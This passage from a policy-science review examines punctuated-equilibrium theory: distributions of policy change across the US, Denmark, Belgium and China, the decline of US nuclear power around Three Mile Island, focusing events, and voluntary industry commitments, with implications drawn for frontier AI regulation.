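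| New York Times stories | 10.18 | 26.87 | 0.28 |
| Executive orders | 9.75 | 12.17 | 0.25 |
| Dow-Jones Industrial Average | 7.63 | – | – |
| Presidential elections | 5.85 | 8.24 | 0.25 |
| Senate elections | 4.52 | 6.14 | 0.22 |
| House elections | 3.67 | 7.17 | 0.30 |

Every score is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, and chance can't explain the difference. Even the lowest score, 3.67 for House elections, is about 19 standard errors above 3. In the 2003 study, the group averages also rose in the expected order, from 6.37 for inputs to 22.84 for the policy process and 72.42 for budgets.

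The order is much less consistent within the groups. Executive orders scored slightly below newspaper stories, even though only the orders commit the government to anything. Statutes scored below hearings, which are far easier to arrange. The stock market scored above all three kinds of election, though it should have had the least friction of all. Among elections, presidential races were the most punctuated on this measure, although the researchers had expected them to be the least.

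Because kurtosis is so sensitive to extremes, Jones and colleagues removed every change above 1,000% and also fitted curves to each distribution. The double exponential fitted all the distributions except those for budgets. The steepness of the fitted curve gives another ranking, in which a lower figure means a longer tail. For increases, the figure was 0.45 for statutes, 0.51 for executive orders, 0.58 for House hearings, 0.65 for Senate hearings and 0.89 for newspaper stories. This ranking is close to the predicted order and puts executive orders next to statutes.

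Budget changes followed a Paretian curve, or power law, which has even heavier tails. Each time the size of a change doubles, the number of changes at least that large falls by the same factor. For increases in budget authority, the fitted exponent was about 0.92, so increases of 100% or more are a little over half as common as increases of 50% or more.

The later scores weaken the stepwise pattern. The score for New York Times stories rose from 10.18 to 26.87, from the level of an input to that of a hearing. On L-kurtosis, statutes score the same as presidential elections and lower than House elections, while budgets still score far above everything else. On kurtosis, however, Senate bill introductions score 66.00, almost level with budget authority. Whether lawmaking is more punctuated than elections or news therefore depends on the measure used.

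### Entering a field and leaving it

Jones and colleagues also compared the two tails of each distribution and found that the tail was longer for increases in activity than for decreases. Governments seem to rush into new fields and withdraw from old ones more cautiously, perhaps because the people who benefit from a programme resist sudden cuts.

Part of this asymmetry comes from how percentage changes are calculated. A topic that goes from four laws to twelve grows by 200%, but when it goes back to four it shrinks by only 67%. The paper reports that the asymmetry largely disappears when changes are measured in each topic's share of the agenda. But Baumgartner and colleagues used shares and still found that large decreases were rarer than large increases in elections, laws and budgets. The difference is probably real, but smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

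This finding applies directly to frontier AI because the field is new to Congress. It suggests that a first general statute, if one comes, is more likely to be large than modest, and that Congress would be slow to undo it. Removing a bad provision would probably take a series of small amendments. An abrupt shift from voluntary commitments to law is therefore more plausible than an abrupt shift back.

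The gap between executive orders (9.75) and statutes (23.81) seems to support the sequence that friction would produce in a new field, in which the president, who can act without Congress, takes frequent, moderate steps and Congress passes a large statute only later.

That sequence is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. The two series have similar fitted curves and the same L-kurtosis, 0.25. Executive orders are also scarce, averaging about three and a half per topic per year across 19 topics, so a rise from two orders to four counts as a doubling. Such noise puts many changes in the middle of the range and may partly explain the low kurtosis.

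Executive orders in Belgium and the United States offer a better comparison, because the whole Belgian cabinet adopts an order together, while an American order needs only one signature. The orders are more punctuated in Belgium, where more people must agree, with a kurtosis of 27.61 and an L-kurtosis of 0.32, against 12.17 and 0.25 in the United States. This evidence is also suggestive at best, because the Belgian series contains only ten yearly changes per topic.

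### Other countries

Baumgartner and colleagues chose Belgium and Denmark because their constitutions differ greatly from the American one. The framers designed the US Constitution to slow government down, while parliamentary systems let a majority act. If American checks and balances caused the punctuated pattern, it should be weaker in Belgium and Denmark.

They assembled 32 series, 13 from the United States, seven from Denmark and twelve from Belgium, and not one was normal. The table gives the averages of their published scores, with kurtosis first and L-kurtosis second. (It treats the 0.025 printed for Danish radio news as a misprint for 0.25.)

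| Stage | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 12.1 / 0.26 | 12.0 / 0.25 | 15.6 / 0.24 |
| Policy process | 28.7 / 0.26 | 23.6 / 0.29 | 15.8 / 0.30 |
| Budgets | 61.3 / 0.51 | 142.6 / 0.46 | 57.8 / 0.64 |

Budgets are the most punctuated in all three countries. The authors conclude that punctuation increases at each stage, and in Denmark it does on both kurtosis and L-kurtosis. The increase from inputs to the policy process appears only in kurtosis in the United States and only in L-kurtosis in Belgium.

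The differences between stages are mostly larger than the differences between countries, and the authors suggest that limits on human attention matter more than constitutional design. A parliamentary system therefore does not guarantee smooth adjustment. The British or Danish government may be just as likely as the American one to ignore a problem with AI for years and then change policy abruptly.

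*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, which Jones, Baumgartner, Breunig and others published in the same year, applied the test to spending alone. It covered the national budgets of the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada, Denmark and Belgium, along with Danish local governments and the American states. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, the changes followed a power law in every series. This is the best-replicated result in the field, but few of the decisions at issue in frontier AI safety, such as whether a company must let outsiders test a model, would show up in a budget.

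### Heavy tails without friction

These findings support the theory only if heavy tails result from how institutions behave, but they can also result from the problems institutions face.

Suppose a government changes policy each year in exact proportion to events. Events follow a normal distribution every year, but in one year out of ten, a war or a recession makes their spread five times as wide. Pooling calm and turbulent years gives a kurtosis of 3 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 625) ÷ (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25)², or about 16.5, even though nobody ignored a warning or blocked a bill. If the variance itself follows an exponential distribution, the pooled changes follow exactly the double-exponential curve that fitted most of the American series.

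Pooling topics can also produce heavy tails. If energy policy is always volatile and agricultural policy always calm, the combined distribution of changes has heavy tails even if the changes in each are normally distributed. Jones and colleagues acknowledged that they might have mixed different processes. They repeated the budget analysis with broader categories and with the long series of total outlays and saw no difference, though they called these tests rudimentary. They also conceded that cascades produce the same heavy tails as friction.

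Baumgartner and colleagues give the best reply to the objection that outside events explain the punctuated pattern. Within one country, Congress, the president and the press all face the same wars and recessions, so if their outputs differ in shape, those events can't be the reason. They also cite a study of French spending since 1820, in which the pattern stayed nearly as strong after the researchers excluded periods of war and foreign occupation.

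The reply works for budgets, which differ sharply from all the other series from the same country. It works less well for lawmaking, because the American figures show no consistent gap. It also doesn't establish how much of the kurtosis shared by all the series comes from events.

*Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once* (Workman and Thomas 2024) provides evidence that inputs matter. It covers the budgets of all 55 counties in West Virginia from 2012 to 2023. The counties have the same basic institutions, so institutions can't explain the differences between them. The most extreme budget changes occurred in the prosperous counties and the very poor ones. In the poor counties, lack of money keeps spending nearly flat until a state or federal grant arrives. Workman and Thomas therefore find that the flow of resources matters when institutions are nearly constant, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues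 hold inputs constant and find that institutions matter.

The objection is strongest for subjects like frontier AI, where major model releases and incidents come unevenly, with quiet months between them. This uneven timing could produce abrupt policy changes even if officials responded to each event promptly and in proportion.

### Disputes over the yardstick

Other critics accept the theory but object to the measure. Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues (2019), in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, point out that L-kurtosis mainly describes the tails, so a high score doesn't establish that most changes are unusually small, which is also part of the theory. The score also comes without a margin of error, so researchers can't tell whether two scores really differ. They also can't use it to test several explanations at once, such as whether debt or a recession made policy more punctuated.

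Their alternative is to fit a *t*-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with adjustable tails. Its variance indicates how incremental ordinary policy is, and its degrees of freedom indicate how extreme the exceptions are. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. The kurtosis is 4 with ten degrees of freedom, 9 with five, and infinite with four or fewer.

They also replaced budgets with a measure of regulation. For each field, they listed the things a government might regulate and the instruments it might use, then calculated the share of possible target-instrument pairs in force. With two possible targets and two possible instruments, a government that taxes both targets but sets limits on neither would score 50%. France's social policy scored about 12% in 1980 and about 16.5% in 2005. The measure suits AI better than a budget does, because a testing requirement costs the state little. However,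 it doesn't capture strictness, so making a rule ten times tougher would leave the score unchanged.

Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues used this measure to examine social, environmental and morality policy in 13 European countries from 1980 to 2013. They wanted to know how economic crises affect policy on subjects that have little to do with the economy, such as abortion or euthanasia. They counted each full year in which a country's economy shrank as a crisis, for a total of 45. During crises, policy on these subjects became more incremental and large changes became less likely, as one would expect if the economy absorbs politicians' attention. The large changes that did occur were particularly extreme.

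If this carries over to AI, a recession would make a general AI law less likely, unless its supporters could present it as part of the response. In that case, the law might be unusually large. If AI itself caused the economic damage, the situation would be different because AI policy would be close to the centre of attention, but the European data contain no comparable case.

Workman and Thomas tested whether the choice of measure changes the answer by comparing L-kurtosis and the *t*-distribution with the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is better known as a measure of income inequality, but here it measures how unequally change is spread over time. In the twenty-value example above, two years account for 53% of all movement, and the Gini coefficient is 0.43, where 0 would mean equal change every year.

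Researchers used 18,834 percentage changes in county spending to rank 55 counties by L-kurtosis, the Gini coefficient and the *t*-distribution. L-kurtosis and the Gini coefficient largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.848, and a typical county moved only three or four places between their rankings. Switching to the *t*-distribution moved a typical county 14 or 15 places. Two unrelated rankings of 55 counties would differ by about 18 places on average, so the *t*-distribution's agreement with the other measures was little better than chance.

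This gives L-kurtosis some support, because a measure built on a different idea produces nearly the same ranking. It doesn't refute Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues. Some disagreement is to be expected, since the *t*-distribution has to fit the whole curve, including the small changes they care about. Workman and Thomas add that the *t*-distribution is hard to fit to data as extreme as theirs. Even for L-kurtosis, they had to drop one observation, a 1.4 million per cent rise in Marion County's capital projects.

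Researchers dispute how to measure punctuation, but budget changes do not look normally distributed on any measure. Claims that one country or institution is more punctuated than another are much less secure, because they may not hold under a different measure.

### Sizes without dates

None of these measures depends on the order of events. In the twenty-value example, the kurtosis would be 8.4 whether the +10% came in the first year or the last. It would also be 8.4 if both large changes came in consecutive years, which would look more like a period of turmoil than two separate punctuations. Jones and colleagues checked their data for such clusters and thought them uncommon, but they didn't study individual cases. The datasets therefore give reason to expect rare, large changes, but they don't show when the next one will come.

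Peter John and Will Jennings examined the yearly speeches in which the British government announces its priorities. Baumgartner and colleagues report that only six of the 27 largest shifts in those priorities came in the first year of a new government. A change of party may matter less to AI policy than people on either side expect.

The other gap is that no series covers promises by private companies. The nearest equivalent is Epp's work on company spending. Researchers can't yet fill the gap by coding the companies' own documents, because there are too few revisions. Anthropic's policy has nine versions and therefore only eight changes, and the kurtosis of eight numbers can't exceed about 6.1, even if seven are identical and the last is enormous. With so few changes, nobody could use kurtosis to distinguish a company that revises its promises smoothly from one that revises them in sudden,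 large steps.

### A dataset on AI policy itself

China has issued enough AI policy to study in bulk. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) compares pairs of Chinese policy directives, each a paragraph from an official document, to determine whether the later one continues, expands, restricts or reverses the earlier one, or concerns a different policy.

The researchers trained a language model on 1,000 pairs labelled by trained experts. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's agreement with the expert labels was 0.524, about the same as the 0.527 between two experts. They then applied the model to about 66,000 pairs of AI-related directives from 1980 to 2024.

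Most pairs were unrelated. In the Xi era, which the researchers date from 2013, the 4,360 related pairs comprised 3,109 continuations, 1,147 expansions, 86 restrictions and 18 reversals. The preceding decade, under Hu Jintao, had 128 continuations, 36 expansions, 10 restrictions and no reversals. In both periods, about seven in ten related pairs continued existing policy, but the ratio of expansions to restrictions rose from 3.6 under Hu to 13.3 under Xi.

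Chang and colleagues take the mixture of expansions and restrictions as evidence against the common Western picture of steadily tightening control. That is hard to judge because their definition of "expansion" includes heavier obligations and stricter requirements as well as wider coverage and more resources. A subsidy for AI research and a new duty to test models could both count as expansions. The figures support the narrower conclusion that the Chinese government has been adding to its AI policy far more often than cutting it back. This fits the American finding that governments enter fields more readily than they leave them.

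Change was also more common at higher levels of government. Among national directives, 9.7% of pairs involved an expansion, restriction or reversal, compared with 7.6% for ministries and 1.6% for provinces. Provincial rates ranged from 0.5% in Jilin to 15.5% in Anhui. National leaders seem to change direction while most provinces continue and implement policy, though a count of national documents alone would miss the changes in provinces like Anhui.

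The rarest labels need the most caution. When both experts chose continuation, expansion or restriction, they agreed on which one in only seven of 20 cases. Reversals are easier to recognise, because a later document often cites and repeals an earlier one. But with more than 65,000 pairs, a false-alarm rate of three in ten thousand would be enough to produce 18 false reversals. The percentages also depend on how the researchers selected pairs, so they aren't estimates for Chinese AI policy as a whole.

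The labels record the direction of each change but not its size, so a minor new reporting duty and a national licensing system would each count as one expansion. Nobody can therefore use them to calculate kurtosis or determine whether China's 1,147 expansions were all small or included a few very large ones.

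## What disasters did to policy: nuclear power and other cases

Budget and agenda datasets record the size of policy changes but contain little information about what caused them, so researchers study causes by reconstructing individual cases. The founding case of punctuated-equilibrium theory is civilian nuclear power in the United States, which Baumgartner and Jones analysed in their 1991 article and again in their 1993 book. American utilities had all but stopped ordering reactors before 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. This timing doesn't fit the common account that the industry stopped growing because the accident frightened the public.

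### An industry with its own committee

Governments were enthusiastic about nuclear power at first. Its promoters offered lower bills, jobs, cleaner air, less imported oil and a peaceful use for nuclear materials, according to Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium*. Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of start a "Downsian mobilization", after the economist Anthony Downs. The public becomes excited about a solution, the government sets up institutions to deliver it, and then everyone except specialists stops paying attention.

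From 1946 to 1977, a single congressional body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, had exclusive jurisdiction over every bill on civilian or military nuclear power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times with legislative authority. It worked closely with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed reactors. According to a 1982 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, many basic decisions were made behind closed doors and then announced. The committee worked largely without statutes, so no law ever committed the country to nuclear power as its main future source of electricity. This suited the industry while the committee lasted, but it left little in law to protect the policy afterwards.

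Baumgartner and Jones coded magazine articles listed in *The Readers' Guide*, stories in the *New York Times* and records of congressional hearings. They added stock indices, regulatory data and a directory of associations, and plotted the trends over decades. They describe the analysis as simple. It can show the order in which things changed, but it can't separate the effects of trends that changed direction within a few years of one another.

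### What had changed before March 1979

Opposition to nuclear power grew from the late 1960s among environmentalists, people living near proposed plants and some nuclear scientists. The scientists mattered a great deal because once experts disagreed in public, outsiders could no longer be dismissed as ignorant. Critics used reactor licensing hearings to raise safety questions, then took their case to other venues.

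| When | What changed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | Critics challenge the safety of proposed reactors | Licensing hearings |
| 1969 | Congress passes the National Environmental Policy Act, which strengthens the case for stricter nuclear regulation | Congress |
| Early 1970s | Judges apply the Act to licensing decisions the commission had already made | Courts |
| 1970s | Negative articles begin to outnumber positive ones | Press |
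| 1970s | State and local governments use planning laws to delay plants | States and localities |
| 1973 | Reactor orders peak at 41 | Utilities |
| 1975–79 | Utilities cancel 40 orders in the four years before the accident | Utilities |
| 1977 | The Joint Committee ends, and several committees take over its work | Congress |
| 1978 | Utilities order two reactors, or none, depending on the source | Utilities |

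Utilities ordered 231 reactors up to the end of 1974 and only 15 afterwards, according to *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001), which dates the last order to 1977. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* counts two more in 1978. A Business Week special report from December 1978, later quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, put that year's orders at zero and described an industry in steep decline. On either count, orders had fallen from their peak to almost nothing in five years, before the accident at Three Mile Island.

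*Subsystem collapse* reproduces Baumgartner and Jones's 1991 definition, in which a subsystem collapses when changes in its organisation let "interests not generally supportive of the involved industry" intrude on policy in critical ways. The nuclear subsystem had collapsed in this sense by 1977 at the latest. By then, opponents could use the courts, several committees and the state governments, and the industry's own committee no longer existed.

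The evidence from cancellations is similar, though less clear. Hultman and Koomey calculate that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Koomey, 2013) answers "no". Although the other 60% of cancellations came after the accident, the yearly rate was not very different before and after. Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* counts 40 cancelled orders in the four years before the accident and another 61 by the mid-1980s. The accident did not start the cancellations, though it may have ended some projects that would otherwise have survived.

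### Lawsuits, costs and demand

To explain why utilities lost interest, Delmas and Heiman emphasise the courts, whose growing influence they explain with a model in which each institution has a preferred policy. The agency proposes a policy, Congress adjusts it if it falls outside what Congress will tolerate, and the courts then interpret the law. Overruling the courts takes effort, so Congress does it only when their interpretation is too far from its preferred policy.

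In an example of the model with invented numbers, nuclear policy runs from 0 (full support for the industry) to 100 (a ban). In the 1960s Congress prefers 20 and tolerates anything from 10 to 30. The courts would like 65, but they can only move policy to 30, because Congress would reverse anything stricter. In the 1970s Congress moves to 50, and its members disagree more, which makes it harder for them to overrule anyone. Congress now tolerates anything from 30 to 70, so the courts can set policy at 65. If Congress had moved to 50 but stayed united, tolerating only 40 to 60, the courts would have had to stop at 60. In this model, a divided legislature gives other venues more power even if it passes nothing itself.

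Opponents could hurt the industry even with lawsuits they lost, because delays were expensive. A plant took between four and sixteen years to build, and its owner could neither convert it to another use nor easily sell it. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 10% would pay $100 million in interest for every year that a finished reactor waited for a licence. Once investors saw that regulators might change the rules during construction, they demanded higher returns. Delmas and Heiman think the groups that sued were deliberately trying to raise these costs.

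Their account dates the start of the industry's rapid decline to about 1971, but utilities placed a record number of reactor orders in 1973. Perhaps utilities took a couple of years to understand what the court decisions would cost them. But growth in electricity demand also slowed during the 1970s, and Time reported that the cost of building a reactor had more than doubled, partly because of inflation and partly because of tighter regulation. The average construction time rose from about seven years in 1970 to twelve at the end of the decade. Regulation clearly contributed to these increases, but we can't tell from the figures how much.

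*The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) reverses the order of events, treating the protest movement as a consequence of the industry's decline. On this account, changes in financial and energy markets threatened the industry in the early 1970s, its political allies rushed to defend it, and their defence gave opponents a visible target. The two accounts can be reconciled because they concern different opponents. Local critics and scientists were challenging licences in the late 1960s, before orders fell. Mass protest, such as the campaign against the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, came after the market had weakened. Opposition raised the industry's costs, and the industry's visible weakness then attracted more opposition, which is the positive feedback that Baumgartner and Jones describe.

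### The same accident, seen from France

France also had a substantial anti-nuclear movement, but it kept building nuclear plants. Delmas and Heiman report that only two French plants were cancelled, compared with 134 in the United States between 1970 and 1989, and that nuclear power came to supply more than 75% of French electricity but never more than 20% of American electricity.

Delmas and Heiman attribute the contrast to how much access opponents had to policymaking. In France the president and the ministries set nuclear policy, and party discipline kept parliament in line. French courts offered activists so little that few tried to sue. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller had earlier suggested that a government's promises to an industry are most credible where power is divided and the courts are independent. Delmas and Heiman accept that this held for American nuclear power until about 1971.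 After that, a newly organised opposition had several ways to influence policy through the same institutions, and the government's promise became much less reliable.

Comparing France and the United States can't settle the matter, because they differed in other ways too. The French utility, Électricité de France, was state-owned, so nervous private investors had far less influence over it. Still, *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power* supports the same conclusion. It follows Sweden, France and West Germany through the oil embargo of 1973–74, Three Mile Island and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and describes very different reactions to the same shocks, which suggests that the event alone doesn't determine the response.

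### What the accident did change

The accident's clearest effect was on public opinion. According to the Wilson Quarterly, a poll by the firm Cambridge just before the accident found that 53% of Americans approved of more nuclear plants and 29% opposed them. Afterwards, opponents became a majority for the first time.

This poll doesn't fit well with the standard account. In the proposal for their book, Baumgartner and Jones wrote that two decades after 1955 Americans were "just as firmly convinced" that nuclear power was dangerous as they had once been of its promise. Press coverage had turned against nuclear power by then, but if the poll is roughly right, most of the public had not, even in early 1979. An industry can lose its policy monopoly while the polls still favor it, because courts, committees and investors can act before most of the public turns against it.

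The public did not reject nuclear power outright either. A few years later, about 60% opposed building new plants, but 54% thought the country should still use nuclear energy and 73% considered it important.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, give the accident a much larger role, arguing that it halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. But the accident can't explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, because the orders stopped first. A more defensible claim is that orders might have recovered in the 1980s if the accident hadn't turned a majority against new plants. This can't be tested. High costs and slow demand make a quick recovery seem unlikely, though hostile public opinion can only have made it harder.

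The accident also led to tighter rules for existing plants, and operators set up a body to inspect one another. In *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, Lichter describes how hearings multiplied and grew more critical as public opinion soured, but cautions against inferring that the officials involved had become as wary as the public. The policy of building ever more reactors had already collapsed before Three Mile Island, and the accident confirmed that collapse. It was, however, an independent cause of the change in public opinion and of stricter supervision.

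### Why an oil spill changed the law and hurricanes mostly didn't

Political scientists call an accident of this kind a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful event that draws public and official attention to an issue at the same time. Deegan, who models disaster policy, calls extreme events only "potential" focusing events because many of them change nothing.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland made the best-known comparison in *After Disaster* (1997). He studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, using news coverage and testimony at congressional hearings. He used the volume and subject of the testimony to judge whether an event had changed the agenda, and the witness lists to see which groups had mobilised. Birkland found that events often changed what Congress discussed, but that the effect depended heavily on who was already organised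 around the issue.

Oil spills are the clearest case of disasters changing the law. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Bills on liability for spills had been stuck in Congress since the 1970s, partly because the House and Senate disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws (preemption). Environmental groups were well organised, anyone could understand the pictures of oil-soaked birds, and Congress already had a bill to pass. It enacted the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990 and let the states keep their stricter laws.

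Hurricanes do far more damage, but no comparable group campaigns between storms for stronger building codes or less coastal construction. Those who come to Congress afterwards mostly need money to rebuild. This fits Deegan's observation that policy after extreme events often favours response and relief over preparing for the next one. The politics of earthquakes are different because seismologists and engineers form a professional community with its own technical proposals. They use each earthquake to argue for research and safer buildings, and they rarely face organised opposition.

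Both supporters and opponents of nuclear power were organised. After Three Mile Island, opponents argued that the accident proved reactors were unsafe, while the industry could point out that the safety systems had contained most of the damage. The physical harm was also hard to see, and nobody had died. Birkland's comparison of nuclear accidents and oil spills is limited because a single accident dominates the American nuclear record and a single spill dominates the oil record, so some apparent differences between the two policy areas may come from the particular events.

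### Large changes without a disaster

A disaster isn't necessary for major policy change either. Baumgartner and Jones count the airline, trucking and telecommunications subsystems among those that were destroyed or radically altered, and no catastrophe caused any of these changes.

In their account of pesticides, as Cairney retells it, the key events were hardly disasters. In 1957 two large campaigns to eradicate insects failed badly. In 1959 the Food and Drug Administration banned the sale of a crop tainted with pesticide residue. Attention shifted from the chemicals' economic benefits to their dangers and ineffectiveness, but critics took about ten years to break down the old arrangements. By the late 1960s environmental groups had support in Congress, the courts and federal and state agencies, and regulation increased sharply.

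Tobacco policy took even longer to change. Critical coverage grew from the 1950s, and the Surgeon General's report of 1964 established the image of smoking as a threat to health. In the mid-1970s, health committees began to hold more hearings on tobacco than agriculture committees did. Court cases and laws in states such as New York and California followed in the 1980s. Smoking killed enormous numbers of people throughout this period, but in separate deaths rather than a single event, and Cairney notes that governments give sudden disasters more attention than routine causes of death that kill more people.

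*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Jones and Baumgartner 2010) points out that powerful groups from another part of the economy often break up a monopoly. It adds that technical expertise and inside contacts may be worth little once a dispute becomes an emotional public campaign. But the incumbents usually fight back, and they often win.

### How often do disasters lead to reform?

We can't answer that question from these cases because of how researchers chose them. Researchers who want to explain a major reform look backwards from it and often find a disaster, but they rarely write books about disasters that changed nothing.

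Suppose a country has 200 serious disasters over several decades and 15 major safety reforms. Twelve of the reforms closely follow a disaster. A researcher who studies only the reforms will find, correctly, that 80% of them followed a disaster. But only 12 of the 200 disasters, or 6%, led to a reform. Both figures describe the same history, and a person who has just watched a disaster happen needs the second. (The numbers are invented.)

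The large budget and agenda datasets avoid this problem for policy change in general, but they don't record which changes followed disasters.

A fairer test includes every country and every event, whatever happened afterwards. Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues did this for natural hazards in a 2021 study in Nature Communications, comparing the number and severity of hazard events in 85 countries with changes in disaster risk policy over eight years. They measured severity by deaths, economic losses and people affected, and controlled for national income, type of hazard and how good each country's policy was to begin with. In general, countries that had more events or worse ones did not improve their policies more than others. Countries with similar experiences of disaster made very different progress.

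This result is an average, so a few disasters could still have led to major reforms. Eight years is also too short to capture a process like the one that ended the pesticides monopoly. Governments already have agencies for floods and storms, whereas an accident with a new technology may reveal that nobody is in charge. Even so, the average result is the better guide to what a single event will do. Any general estimate of how often disasters lead to major reform would depend on how "disaster" and "major" are defined.

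Downs's "issue-attention cycle" gives one reason to expect a low figure. The public becomes alarmed about a problem and enthusiastic about solving it, then discovers that a solution would be expensive and moves on to something else. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood were more optimistic about reform, because they found that governments reorganise more when public attention is high. Both can be true if a government acts before people notice the expense, which would give an advantage to whoever already has a plan.

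### Four conditions to look for

Cases in which an event led to large change tend to share four conditions: people could see or easily imagine the harm, an organised group had a proposal ready, that group had access to a venue with the power to act, and the existing policy's favourable image had weakened before the event. The table applies these conditions to the cases above, though some entries are matters of judgement.

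| Case | Visible harm | Group with a proposal | Venue able to act | Image already weakened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Congress | Partly | Major statute within seventeen months |
| Three Mile Island, in the US | Feared more than seen | Yes, on both sides | Courts, regulator, states | Yes in the press, not in polls | Stricter supervision; orders had already stopped |
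| Three Mile Island, in France | Abroad only | Opponents organised | None open to them | Unclear | Construction continued |
| Hurricanes in the US | Yes | Few for prevention | Congress | No | Mostly relief |
| Pesticide failures, 1957–59 | Limited | Only later | Only later | No, it began to weaken then | Strict regulation after about ten years |

Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. Hurricanes do enormous visible harm but have led to little policy change because no organised group wants prevention. France had an organised group, but it achieved little because it lacked a venue. The list also doesn't give the probability that a disaster will change policy. It was drawn from cases whose outcomes were already known, so it is bound to fit them reasonably well, and a proper test would have to use other events.

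It also has to be filled in before the outcome is known, because an observer who has seen a reform can always decide that the old image must have been weak. Press tone, the number of committees holding hearings and investors' behaviour can all be recorded beforehand.

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a warning shot as an event in which AI visibly causes significant but not catastrophic damage. It advises people who want to influence the policy response to work on media coverage before such an event occurs. The history of nuclear power supports the advice about timing, but nuclear critics had also spent a decade in licensing hearings and courtrooms, which probably mattered at least as much as the coverage. Opinion polls in early March 1979, before the accident, suggested that nuclear power's image was sound.

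## When other industries' voluntary rules held and when they failed

A focusing event can create self-governance as well as end it. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators agreed to inspect one another. Chemical companies adopted a common safety code after a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. But within months of the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government required a kind of safety system that the offshore oil industry had fought to keep voluntary.

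### Restraint as a way to avoid a law

Companies may restrain themselves because restraint costs less than the law they would otherwise face. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this as a form of entry deterrence. A business can keep a rival out of its market by building so much capacity that prices would fall too low for the rival to profit. Similarly, consumers must pay to organise and lobby for a law, and companies can deter them by voluntarily making them well enough off that a law would add too little to justify the expense.

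Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would cut pollution by an amount worth 10 to consumers, and that campaigning for it would cost them 4. If companies do nothing, consumers gain 6 by campaigning. If companies voluntarily make cuts worth slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, so consumers don't campaign, even though the cuts are well short of what the law would have required. If a campaign would cost 9, cuts worth slightly more than 1 are enough to prevent it.

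A scandal makes campaigning easier, because people are already angry and paying attention. If the cost of a campaign falls from 4 to 1, cuts worth 6 no longer prevent one, and companies must raise them to 9 or face legislation. A scandal can therefore strengthen voluntary rules or end them, depending partly on whether companies act before legislators do.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. The measure is indirect, since people who join such groups may also sue polluters or buy from cleaner companies.

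Experiments also suggest that companies can reduce demand for stricter regulation by adopting voluntary programmes. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the American Political Science Review, reports that relatively modest programmes had this effect on voters, activists and government officials. In punctuated-equilibrium theory, this is negative feedback, because the companies' concession keeps the existing arrangement in place. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The Joint Commitment does not include Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer, so it may reassure people less than a complete agreement would.

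### Promises in a model of an AI race

The threat of law explains why companies make promises, but a company might still break one to get ahead of a competitor. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study when companies keep such promises.

In their basic game, two developers race to finish an AI system, which takes a careful developer 100 rounds of work on average. Working safely costs 1 unit per round. Working unsafely costs nothing and is, in one of their main settings, 1.5 times as fast. The developers share 4 units of market income per round in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000, and they split it if they tie. An unsafe developer also risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If the risk is 50%, the formulas give these average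 earnings per round:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer earns | 76.2 | 38.5 |

These earnings form a prisoner's dilemma. At this speed advantage, individual and joint interests conflict when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers end up working safely without any agreement. Below it, both earn more by taking the risk.

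Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other, before the race, to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one developer breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer who punishes also loses some speed. Developers who decline to promise face no penalty. This allows five strategies: promise and comply, promise and cheat, refuse and work unsafely, refuse and work safely anyway, or promise, comply and punish cheats. The researchers calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns most.

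Most developers openly refused to promise when risk was low, and most worked safely without promising when it was high. Promises mattered in the lower part of the conflict range, where developers who kept their word and punished cheats became the most common. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promised and then cheated. Promises also worked less well when an institution imposed weaker penalties. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments need enforcement to be effective, and they distinguish promises backed by penalties from ordinary "soft law", which resembles what AI companies have now.

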